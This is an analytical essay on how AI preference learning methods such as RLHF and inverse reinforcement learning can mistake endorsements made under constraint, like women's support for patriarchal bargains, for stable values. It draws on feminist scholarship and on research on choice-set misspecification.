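# Constraints or values: how AI preference learning should treat endorsements that depend on limited options

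## How AI systems learn from what people say they prefer

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, comparisons, demonstrations or statements. Developers rely on it when they cannot specify in advance what a good result looks like, as is usually the case for chatbots. Suppose a woman says, in a survey or to a chatbot, that wives should not work outside the home. She says so because, where she lives, a wife who takes a job loses her family's protection. Staying at home is her best available option, and she supports the rule against wives working. If she could take a job and keep the protection, she would stop supporting the rule.

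Her statement is sincere, and it is probably a good guide to what she will do next year, but a bad guide to what she would do somewhere else. Her option set is the alternatives she can actually choose from. The loss of protection is a constraint, a feature of her situation that removes an option or attaches a penalty to it. A value is something she cares about for its own sake, and it stays the same when her option set changes. Her support for the rule does change, so it is an option-conditional preference (a descriptive label, not an established term). Deniz Kandiyoti calls the rules of such a trade, compliance in return for protection and security, a patriarchal bargain.

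Depending on how it learns, an AI system trained on many statements like hers may record the deal as a value. It may then give the same advice to a woman whose family would be glad to see her work.

### From comparisons to scores

The best-known method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, describes the usual procedure, which begins with a labeller reading a prompt and two candidate answers and picking the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some early projects let labellers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training.

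People are not perfectly consistent, so the next step needs a model of choice with some error in it. The standard one is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann-rational or softmax choice. It assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, U(c'))}$$

Here C is the set of options, U(c) is the utility of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person picks the best option nearly every time.

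With two options and β set to 1, the predicted choices depend only on the gap d between the two utilities. Suppose 100 women in the position described above compare two answers about whether a wife should take a job, and 90 prefer the one that advises staying at home. Then 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.9, so d = ln 9, and "stay at home" gets a utility about 2.2 higher than "take the job". If the women had split evenly, the gap would be zero.

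So far this yields utilities only for answers that somebody has compared. To score other answers, developers train a reward model, a function that scores outcomes or responses by how much people are predicted to prefer them. In the usual design, described by Lambert, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. They then adjust the model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the labeller's choice. If the chosen answer scores 2.2 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.1. If it scores 2.2 lower, the penalty is about 2.3, and training makes a larger correction. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no labeller saw, and developers train the chatbot to produce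 answers that score well.

A reward model usually learns from many labellers at once. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling their preferences this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up rankings. Nobody votes to adopt this rule, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it an implicit aggregation rule and distinguishes it from society's preferences.

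Developers now train chatbots on worked examples and tasks with checkable answers as well as on human comparisons, and many use AI systems as labellers. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. But an AI labeller gets its standards from human text and human feedback, so using one moves the problem to the labeller's own training without removing it.

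Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour instead of from comparisons. A person drives a car or moves a robot's arm, and the learner looks for the rewards that would make those movements sensible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the noisy-choice formula covers both comparisons and demonstrations like these, along with spoken instructions, physical corrections and even switching a robot off. In each case the person picks something from a set. The learner knows the set in a comparison, because the labeller saw exactly two answers, but has to assume one for a demonstration, typically every movement the person could conceivably have made.

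### Where a choice turns into a value

An AI system can badly misread a person's preferences if it assumes they could have chosen any option. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup. An expert can hold the cup upright throughout, but a beginner struggles to keep it from tipping over. If the robot's software assumes that the beginner could have shown any movement, it will infer that they preferred to tip the cup and want to spill the drink. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such errors by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one.

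The woman's case has the same structure. In the formula, a choice is evidence only about the options in C, the set in the denominator. If C includes "take a job and keep the family's protection", her staying at home counts as evidence against her wanting to work. She doesn't have that option, and if C leaves it out, her choice shows only that she prefers home with protection to a job without it.

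To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that protection is worth 3 units to each of the women and that a job is worth 0.8 units more than staying at home. Home with protection then scores 3 and a job without it scores 0.8. The gap is 2.2, and 90% choose home, as in the example above. Without the penalty, a job with protection scores 3.8 against 3 for home with protection, and 69% choose the job. A reward model that had attributed the whole 2.2 to staying at home would still predict that 90% choose home.

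This mistake comes from how the options are described, not from the formula. The formula implies that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, so it already treats utilities, like values, as stable when the option set changes. "Home with protection" can keep the same utility as the option set grows, but "home" cannot if the description leaves out the protection.

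A labeller's choice between two answers depends on two sets of options. One is the answers on the screen, and the other is the lives she could lead, which partly shape her sense of what good advice looks like. The learner knows exactly which answers she saw, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. But the data don't record which lives were open to her. The standard reward model takes in a prompt and an answer but no information about the circumstances of the person who judged them.

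The circumstances are also unlikely to appear in the text. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can connect abstract human rights to people's living conditions, starts by observing that people write about what is unusual and rarely state the constraints they deal with every day. Someone who has always known that working wives lose their family's support may see no reason to mention it.

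Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that labellers in RLHF mostly do not report what they want for themselves. They answer narrower questions, such as how well a response follows an instruction or whether it is harmful. This is a fair objection, but it limits the worry to questions about how to live rather than removing it. When the request is to fix a piece of code, the labeller's family seems irrelevant. When the request is for advice on whether a wife should take a job, the labeller has to decide which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and if she has seen what happens to wives who work, she will judge the answer that keeps them at home to be less harmful.

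### What alignment theorists have said

Researchers on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have known for some time that preferences can reflect bad circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel notes that revealed preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, are reliable only for choices people face, and then raises three problems of principle. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or neglect of the future. Second, people have preferences about how others should behave, some of them malicious, and satisfying these could restrict other people's freedom. Third, preferences adapt to people's circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist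 Amartya Sen, who wrote that a person with a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others" who grew up in better conditions. A system that learned from such preferences would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

The woman's statement does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is partly a preference about other people, since a rule for wives applies to other wives too. Whether it is adaptive depends on whether the theory of adaptive preference requires the adaptation to be unconscious or harmful. Unlike Sen's person, who has come to want less, the woman may want a job as much as she ever did and have simply worked out what she would lose by taking one.

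The obvious repair is to align AI systems with informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Gabriel objects that a rational and well-informed person can still have harmful aims. The woman's case raises a more basic difficulty. She knows the penalty better than any outsider does, and her reasoning is sound, but she lacks another option. Correcting for ignorance and error therefore leaves her preference unchanged.

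Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind, also describe an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Their example is a person who clicks on a link that does her no good, which is quite different from a bargain over family protection. A more relevant remark in the same chapter is that people who create technologies shape the options individuals have. If that is right, an assistant that advises a great many families to keep wives at home could help maintain the constraint behind the statements it learned from.

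Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most thorough treatment. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about these things and can serve as "proxies for our values", but they should not be the target of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish two ways a social norm can shape what someone prefers. A person may follow the norm because it is convenient, or the concern may be part of who they are, as with a parent's concern for a child. Two labellers could therefore choose the same answer for these different reasons, and a reward model trained only on their choices would treat them alike.

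They propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Among other things, a good assistant avoids unwarranted extrapolation of preferences from one context to another. This is sound advice for the woman's case, but it leaves open which extrapolations are unwarranted. They acknowledge that when preferences have adapted to an oppressive environment, asking for more informed preferences does not settle what the system should do. They add that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones.

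Much of the writing since then restates the point. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence for alignment, not as its final standard, in part because they may have "adapted to oppressive conditions". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that researchers rarely explicitly address the difference between values and preferences, and that feedback is treated the same way whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

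Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and offer tests. They argue that RLHF relies on the assumptions that each labeller has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the truth when labellers disagree. They question the first two, drawing on decades of research in which people gave survey answers without having a settled opinion. Using two existing datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, a large effect and a good reason to check feedback before training on it. But their tests of a genuine preference are whether it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. The woman's endorsement could pass all of these tests for as long as the penalty lasts.

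*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) offers a rival diagnosis, that even coherent preferences are the wrong target. The paper calls for fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room beyond them for people's differing values. It is hard to see how these standards would help here, since advice to stay at home can be accurate, honest and lawful and still recommend a bargain to someone who doesn't need to make it.

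That leaves three main ways to handle the woman's statement. A system can model the limits as part of her environment, treating the loss of protection as a fact about where she lives and inferring what she cares about from the choices she makes given that fact. It can ask for her counterfactual preference, which is what she would choose if she had more options, such as a job she could take without losing anything at home. Or it can defer to her, acting on her current choice without correcting for the conditions under which she made it.

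## Endorsements that are bargains, and how they differ from values

Choosing among these approaches requires a way to tell a bargain from a value. Let O be the woman's present option set, v her values and x an option she lacks. Her support for the rule against wives working is option-conditional, and depends on the lack of x, when

$$\text{she endorses the rule at } (O,\, v) \quad \text{but not at } (O \cup \{x\},\, v)$$

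The test is to add a specified option, hold her values fixed, and see whether her endorsement disappears. In her case, the option is a job she could take without losing her family's protection.

The new option has to be specified because a person may still endorse a rule after gaining one option but not after gaining another. A law that lets wives take jobs adds little for a woman whose family will still withdraw its protection if she does. The new option should also provide the good she was getting from the rule, and not much else. A woman who truly wants to stay at home may go out to work if someone offers her a fortune, but that shows only that she wanted the money more.

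Her values have to stay fixed because almost any endorsement would disappear if enough about the person changed. Suppose the woman moved to a city, made new friends and after ten years came to despise the old rule. Her values may have changed along with her options, so her current view is poor evidence of why she supported the rule.

Decision theorists draw a closely related distinction between fundamental and derived preferences (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023, *Preference Change*). A derived preference is grounded in and justified by another preference together with a belief, while a fundamental preference has no other preference behind it. Suppose someone is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left-hand one has won. Her new preference for that ticket is derived from her belief that it won and her desire for a winning ticket, which hasn't changed. The woman's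 support for the rule derives in the same way from her wish for protection and her belief that she would lose that protection if she took a job.

Derived preferences and option-conditional preferences do not match exactly. In the version of decision theory that goes back to Leonard Savage, Strohmaier and Messerli count a change in the available acts, such as adding an option, as a fundamental change. Their own account suits the woman's case better, because it treats preferences as mental states that rest on one another, and her new choice would still rest on her wish for protection. A preference can also be derived without being option-conditional. Someone who takes a medicine because she believes it works would stop on learning that it doesn't, even if her options stayed the same.

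### The rules of the game

The idea that women trade compliance for security comes from Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). Kandiyoti objected to treating patriarchy as one uniform system. She argued that different forms of male dominance present women with different "rules of the game", and that women work out strategies within them. She had reservations about the word "bargain" because it usually describes an agreement between rough equals, and women usually negotiate from the weaker side. But she thought "contract" and "deal" failed to capture how fluid and tense these arrangements are.

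Her argument rests on a contrast between two simplified types. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, polygyny (marriage of one man to several wives) offered women little security, since a wife usually had to support herself and her children, but it left her some independence, often including her own crops or trade. Wives had little to gain from depending on their husbands, and they openly resisted attempts to make them do so. When a rice scheme in Gambia gave irrigated land and credit only to men, custom protected their wives from having to work on it for nothing, so the men had to pay them wages or lend them a plot. In the Mwea rice settlement in Kenya, where women had no plots of their own and no control over men's earnings, wives commonly left their husbands.

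Kandiyoti calls the other type "classic patriarchy" and finds its clearest cases in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia. A family marries its daughter very young into the household of her husband's father, where she ranks below all the men and the senior women, especially her mother-in-law. She normally has no claim on her father's property. In Muslim communities women have inheritance rights, but a woman who claims her share could lose the favour of her brothers, the only people she can turn to if her husband mistreats or divorces her. She gains a place in the family by bearing sons. When they marry, she gains authority over their wives, and she relies on her sons' loyalty for security in old age.

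This helps explain why a woman might support such a system as well as obey it. Its rules also require loyalty from sons, service from daughters-in-law and support from husbands, and a woman who has already served as a young bride has good reason to want others to meet these obligations. The woman in the example may likewise want the rule against wives working to apply to everyone, if she fears that families would feel less duty to protect wives once wives began to earn.

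Reform can then look like a broken promise to people who have kept their side of a bargain and are still owed the benefits. China's Marriage Law of 1950 banned arranged marriage and gave women the right to divorce. Kandiyoti, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Margery Wolf, recounts that women resisted the law even though they were supposed to be its main beneficiaries. Wolf also found that suicide rates rose sharply from the 1930s among Chinese women over 45. Earlier, the rates had been highest among young women, especially new brides. She linked the change to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away older women's power as mothers-in-law. Suicide figures alone can't establish that explanation, but it fits the timing.

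Kandiyoti explains veiling in a similar way. As poverty and wage labour broke up the old households, many women had to work outside the home, often through no choice of their own, which put their respectability at risk. By veiling, they could show that they still deserved protection. She also interprets many Iranian women's enthusiasm for Ayatollah Khomeini's calls to keep women at home as a response to an implied promise that men would take more responsibility. She sees a parallel in the United States, where some women campaigned against abortion partly because they thought separating sex from childbearing would make it easier for men to avoid their obligations.

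One of her historical examples is close to a case of adding an option. Yoruba women in Lagos enthusiastically accepted Christian marriage, although it made wives more dependent, because they expected it to protect them better. Giving people more options does not necessarily lead them to choose what an outsider hopes they will.

All this evidence is only suggestive. Kandiyoti calls her comparison a "mere sketch", and she assembled it from other researchers' fieldwork. The regions differ in many ways besides the terms of marriage, and no one in these cases added one option while keeping the rest of women's circumstances the same.

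Kandiyoti adds a qualification that makes it harder to sort endorsements into bargains and values. Patriarchal bargains inform women's rational choices, but they also shape "the more unconscious aspects of their gendered subjectivity", roughly their sense of themselves as women, because girls grow up surrounded by these bargains. A bride's expectation of one day holding authority encourages her to internalise the system thoroughly, so her strategy can help form her values. An AI system would therefore be wrong to treat all support for restrictive norms as strategic, just as it would be wrong to treat it all as heartfelt.

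In *Rose-Tinted Patriarchy*, an essay on scholarship that emphasises women's agency, Alice Evans argues that everyone weighs trade-offs and penalties, and that people's choices also come from socialised desires and a concern for approval. In Rajasthan, people so glorified the burning of widows that elite widows threw themselves onto the funeral pyre. Showing that women strategise therefore does little to explain why some societies subjugate them. Evans is right about that, but the test for a bargain is only meant to establish whether a particular endorsement would last if a particular penalty were removed. Endorsements can differ in this respect even if everyone strategises.

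### Choices that come in bundles

A woman often accepts what Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, calls a "bundle of elements". The woman wants some of the elements and not others, but lacks the power to keep only the ones she wants.

Narayan's main example is the Pirzada women, members of a Sufi community in Delhi who wear the burqa, a garment that covers the whole body. Many complain that it makes them giddy in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and they call themselves "frogs in a well". Yet for many of them the burqa is part of who they are, and going without it would be worse than the heat. Others point out that it lets them rush out in their old housework clothes, or slip off to the cinema with a friend after telling their husbands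 they are going to the bazaar. They also care about their elders' approval and their reputation in the community.

Narayan uses the Pirzada women to reject two stereotypes. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she endorses everything about the practice. The Pirzada women fit neither description, and they also differ from one another. Narayan also argues about when the state should respect such choices, but that is a separate matter.

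The test is harder to apply to bundles, because a woman can value one part of a package and accept the rest only because her options are limited. If she wears the burqa only to protect her reputation, she would stop once her reputation no longer depended on it. If the burqa is part of her identity, she would keep wearing it, but she might still eagerly accept the chance of an education. In that case she values veiling, but her acceptance of the seclusion that comes with it is option-conditional. A dataset that records only that she "supports veiling" misses this difference.

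Some women themselves separate modesty from the requirement to stay at home. Agarwal (1997), in *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations*, quotes a garment worker in Dhaka who said that the best purdah (the seclusion of women) is "the burkah of the mind", and that people say paid work violates purdah only to keep women down. On the simplest reading, she still valued modesty but no longer believed it required staying at home. But she may have needed the wages first and reinterpreted purdah afterwards, in which case her idea of modesty had itself adapted to her new circumstances.

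### What else the same words can mean

A woman might have at least four other reasons for saying that wives should not work outside the home. She may have stopped wanting what she can't have, be wrong about her options, be telling listeners what they want to hear, or hold the rule as a value. The table shows how her stated support would respond to three changes, each made separately.

| Source of her stated support | She gains a job that keeps her protection | She learns the truth about her present options | She answers in private |
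|---|---|---|---|
| A bargain | Ends | Stays | Stays |
| Sour grapes | May end or stay | Stays | Stays |
| A mistaken belief | She already has this option without knowing it | Ends | Stays |
| A wish to please the listener | May stay | May stay | Ends |
| A settled value | Stays | Stays | Stays |

"Sour grapes" comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it to raise a problem for utilitarianism. If justice consists in satisfying people's wants, then keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that, on Elster's account, the change happens unconsciously, in response to the pain of having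 desires that one can't fulfil.

The woman who has struck a bargain still wants the job, whereas a woman with sour grapes would say it was not worth having. It is harder to predict how the second woman would respond if the job became available. She might want it again or keep saying it was not worth having, so an endorsement that persists when a new option appears is not necessarily a settled value.

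There is some evidence that people adapt in this way. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies of political and social outcomes for which people were not responsible. People adjusted how desirable they judged a future event to be according to how likely it seemed. It is less clear how often this happens over a lifetime of deprivation. Robeyns reports a British cohort study in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. Some who left may have lowered their hopes, but others may have left as part of a bargain, because their families needed another wage. Robeyns also cites a development studies review that found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt their preferences.

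A mistaken belief is easier to deal with, at least in principle. If the woman's family would go on protecting her, the option she wants already exists and she only needs to find out. As in the lottery ticket case, new information would change her derived preference but not her fundamental one. If the penalty is real, accurate information will confirm her view. Agarwal's advice for practical work with women covers both possibilities. She puts less weight on making women realise that they deserve better than on helping them believe that they can do better, and on strengthening their position so that they actually can.

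Statements made to please a listener are the hardest to tell from bargains. Agarwal points out that it is difficult to infer from a woman's outward behaviour whether she fully accepts an unequal order, partly accepts it, fears defying it or believes she has no alternative. She therefore turns to research that recorded women's views where they could speak freely, or observed what they did out of their husbands' sight. In Bangladeshi villages, women told interviewers about one wife who stored rice in another woman's house to hide it from her husband, and another who had a neighbour raise a goat for her. Most said they hid money of their own around the house, for example in the roof or under stacked cloth. In Pakistan's North-West Frontier Province, wives who secretly sell grain see the proceeds as fair payment for their work, though their husbands consider the sales theft.

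Agarwal uses this evidence against Amartya Sen's suggestion that deprived people, including women in traditional societies, often come to accept an unequal order as legitimate. "Compliance need not imply complicity," she writes. Her examples are good evidence against widespread sour grapes, since people don't hide goats to get something they have stopped wanting. But they also raise a problem for the idea of a bargain. If women privately reject a rule, their public support for it misreports their view, and they do not endorse the rule at all.

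Kandiyoti's account makes that line hard to draw, because visible propriety is part of what women offer in exchange for protection. A woman may praise the rule to an interviewer for the same reason she veils. A secret ballot on the rule would help separate the cases, since a woman who relied on it to hold her husband to his duties would vote to keep it, while one who had only said what was expected would vote to abolish it. Agarwal suggests the answer varies by issue even for the same women, who may believe that child care is women's responsibility and still oppose domestic violence and male control over cash.

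### Whether a bargain is an adaptive preference

Many philosophers now use "adaptive preference" more broadly than Elster did. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), ties the term to an objective but deliberately vague idea of basic flourishing. Robeyns quotes Khader's definition, under which a person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were not conducive to that flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in conditions that were.

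The last part of Khader's definition resembles the test for a bargain, but it concerns what a person would prefer if their past had been different, while the test concerns what they would prefer if their options changed now. The definition also requires harm, which the test does not. A man who supports a new motorway because his town has no railway has an option-conditional preference, but nobody would call him oppressed. Conversely, a woman who grew up in servitude and came to value it for its own sake could meet Khader's definition even if no new option would change her preference now.

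Khader's taxonomy nevertheless includes forced trade-offs, which are bargains a person makes because her options are limited. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a philosophy thesis, objects that clear cases of this kind are not adaptive preferences. Its example is a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good for her daughter, but she can't feed the girl, who will survive only if she marries a man with money. The thesis would reserve the term for psychological traits that lead people to make irrational or uninformed decisions which perpetuate their own oppression. The mother's decision is neither irrational nor uninformed, and the thesis argues that treating it as if it were invites the wrong kind of help and risks testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word less credit than it deserves.

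AI developers face that risk as much as aid workers do. If they filtered out "adaptive" feedback on the assumption that it came from confused people, they would discard some of the best-informed testimony about what happens to women who break the rules. But the proposed definition leaves only irrational or ill-informed people in the category, and Khader had argued specifically against treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. She also warns practitioners against explaining structural constraints as psychology, misreading people's trade-offs, and failing to recognise forms of flourishing in cultures or classes unlike their own. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of how ordinary people judge a woman who endures domestic violence, notes that under several existing theories, acceptance may be a sound response to the available alternatives. The dispute over the mother is therefore largely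 about terminology, since neither side thinks better reasoning would solve her problem.

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* offers a better solution, which is to replace "preferences" with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. In these terms, the woman who stays at home to keep her family's protection has made an adapted choice, and her desires may not have changed. The fox has an adapted desire. Someone who has wrongly concluded that no family would tolerate a working wife has an adapted belief.

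The paper treats adapted values as the most serious kind, because a person's values are central to her sense of meaning and self, and trying to change them can cause lasting distress and weaken her ability to act. Some are sacred values, which a community regards as infinitely valuable, and even weighing them against other goods violates them. Asking what someone would take in return for giving up a rule could therefore insult her if she holds the rule sacred, though the same question is harmless if she accepted the rule as a bargain.

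### Three hard cases

A devout woman who would veil whatever her options were passes the test for a value. Her preference may still be derived from a wish to obey God and a belief about what God requires, but it does not depend on what else she could choose. She may also gain protection or standing from veiling, but as long as her devotion is enough by itself, she would veil without those rewards. Showing that a woman benefits from a norm therefore does not show that she supports it for the benefit. Her support for a rule that makes other women veil needs a separate test. She might veil anywhere but support compulsion only because, where she lives, men harass women on streets where some go unveiled.

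The older woman in classic patriarchy is harder to classify, because the rule that once did her so much harm now benefits her. If she wants control over her daughters-in-law mainly as insurance against a destitute old age, a reliable pension might end her support for the rule. If she enjoys the authority itself, she would still support the rule if she had a pension. Her endorsement would then rest on a value rather than a bargain, but we should be careful about acting on it because she can satisfy that value only by harming younger women.

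Her age also limits which options are worth adding. A job that let her keep her family's protection might have changed her mind at 18 but be of no use to her at 60. The test applies to options she could use now, and adding them cannot make up for the ones she lacked as a bride. If a reform frees her daughters-in-law and leaves her with nothing, it takes away an option she was counting on, so an observer can learn little from her opposition about whether she would have chosen the system in the first place.

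A woman may start keeping to the rule for protection, then come to believe in it and teach it to her daughters. If she would keep to it today even without the penalty, the test counts it as a value. The economist Gary Becker's well-known thesis cannot easily explain her case, because it treats tastes as fixed and universal and allows only people's information and circumstances to change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes one model consistent with the thesis, in which new information accounts for every change in preference, and more general models that relax its assumptions. Kandiyoti's remarks on gendered subjectivity point towards the more general models. If a bargain can shape what a woman cares about, it can become a value, and she may not be able to say when it did.

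An AI system that advises this woman has good reason to treat the value as hers, however she came to hold it. The system has much less reason to use her value to predict what other women would want if they had never faced the penalty, because without the penalty she might never have adopted it.

When a woman still supports an arrangement after gaining a new option, it can be unclear whether she has come to believe in it. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after getting access to small loans, which supporters had expected to empower them. The essay finds that neither adaptive preferences nor rational choice under constraint satisfactorily explains some of these cases, and instead uses recognition theory, which concerns people's need for respect and esteem from others.

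That suggests the threat of losing their community's respect may have constrained the women instead of a lack of money, in which case the loan was the wrong option to add. But anyone who believes an endorsement is a bargain can make this reply after every failed test by pointing to another option that nobody has tried. The claim is worth testing only if they name the option before seeing whether the woman changes her mind.

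## Modelling the limits as part of the environment

The first of the three approaches puts the woman's constraints in her option set rather than her utilities. A system that learned her utilities this way could apply them in a town with different rules without including the penalty.

In a simple example, a woman gains utility a from working outside the home and b from having her family's protection, with true values a = 1 and b = 2. She can either stay home with protection, for a utility of 2, or work without it, for a utility of 1. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, she stays home 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. If she could work and keep the protection, her utility would be 3, and she would prefer that to staying home with protection by the same margin of 1.

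A learner whose model includes only her two real options correctly infers from the 73% that b is 1 higher than a. It can't infer more than that, because a = −1 and b = 0 would produce the same choices.

### One option too many

Now let the learner wrongly assume that she could also have worked with protection. Its formula for her most common choice becomes

$$P(\text{home with protection}) = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{a} + e^{b} + e^{a+b}}$$

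At the true values of a and b, this learner would predict that she picks work with protection 67% of the time. She never does, so the learner must lower both values together, keeping b 1 higher than a to match the split between the two options she has. With a = −1 and b = 0, the predicted share for work with protection falls to 21%. With a = −3 and b = −2, it falls to 3.5%. Lowering them further always improves the fit, so the best-fitting values of a and b both go to minus infinity.

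To the learner, the woman seems to have turned down a job that had no downside for her and, when she did work, to have turned down protection that had no downside either. It therefore infers that she hates both work and protection, the two things she was choosing between. Developers usually penalise extreme values, which would keep the estimates from falling past some negative number, but that number would depend mostly on the penalty and very little on what she values.

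The error also depends on which other options the learner adds. If it includes a fourth option, staying at home without protection, with a utility of 0, the formula splits into a separate choice about work and a separate choice about protection. She works 27% of the time, which gives a = ln(0.27/0.73) = −1. She has protection 73% of the time, which gives b = 1. The learner now has the right sign for protection but still infers that she dislikes work. It would predict that 27% of women like her would take a job if they had protection either way, but the true figure is 73%.

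### How much harm a mistaken option set does

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, examines what happens when a robot learns from a person's choices but is wrong about which options the person had. It classifies these errors by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one, and by whether the real set includes the best option. It measures their effects as regret, the reward the robot loses by learning from the wrong set instead of the right one.

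| Does the person have the best option? | The learner's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Contains all the real options and some extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves out some real options and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Contains all the real options and some extra ones | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves out some real options and adds others | 2.059 |

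The experiments used four 20×20 gridworlds, simple simulated maps with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best route from the set available to them. A simulated robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and extra steps, and planned its own route. Each class of error had 24 trials. The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high mean in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

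Those disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the learner assumes they had. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes that every other available route was shorter and had less lava, so it infers that the person likes long routes and lava, when the person actually wants to avoid both.

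The woman's case belongs in the fourth row, because the learner's set contains both of her real options plus a better one that she lacks. The mean of 0.228 covers random sets on toy maps and can hide much larger individual errors. The calculation above shows that an error in this class can be total. Freedman and colleagues also built a less random example, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot treated this route as one the person had seen and rejected, and its regret was 0.666.

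From these results they suggest that developers should err towards assuming a large choice set. Extra options did no harm on average when the person already had the best one, and a large set is less likely to omit the person's real options, the omission that makes the worst class possible. This is sensible advice for a robot watching someone who could have done almost anything, but it fails when the person lacks the best option. A larger assumed set is more likely to include that option, and the learner then treats the person's lack of it as dislike. Random sets also understate the problem, because a real constraint can remove exactly what people would choose, as a rule against wives working removes the combination of marriage and paid work that many wives would choose.

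They prove that the average regret is zero if the person's set and the learner's set are as likely to be swapped as not, and if the person would make the same choice from either. Any harm from one arrangement is then cancelled by the benefit from the swapped one. The woman's case meets neither condition, because the learner's set is always larger and she would usually choose differently from it, so the theorem offers no reassurance there.

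A small set is also preferable because the learner can detect when it is wrong. If someone picks an option that the learner had assumed was impossible, its assumptions must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour. The learner can't detect a set that is too large in this way, because the woman never picks the option she lacks, whether or not she wants it.

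### Learning the constraints from behaviour

A learner can try to infer the option set instead of assuming it, which researchers call inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but a lion is sitting on it, so an expert takes the upper one. A robot that knows the expert wants to arrive quickly can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learns of the lion.

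The method holds the utilities in the noisy-choice formula fixed and looks for options to remove from the denominator. Removing an attractive option that nobody picked makes every observed choice more probable. With the utilities fixed at a = 1 and b = 2, the learner gives home with protection a probability of 24% when work with protection is in the set, and 73% when it is not. The second figure matches what she does, so the learner rightly infers that something stops her from having both work and protection.

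Anwar and colleagues trained a neural network to find such constraints for simulated robots, favouring the fewest that would explain the behaviour. They then applied the constraints learned from a walking robot to a simpler robot and to a copy of the walking robot with two legs disabled. Both performed as well as an expert. The constraints from two comparison methods were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than one trained without constraints.

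They justify the transfer by observing that constraints are often "part of the environment" and the same for everyone, as a speed limit is for all vehicles. Social penalties are less uniform. One family may withdraw its protection from a wife who works, while the family next door is glad of the money. A learner that inferred the constraint from the first family and applied it to the second would again confuse constraints with values, this time by attributing the second wife's choices to a penalty she doesn't face.

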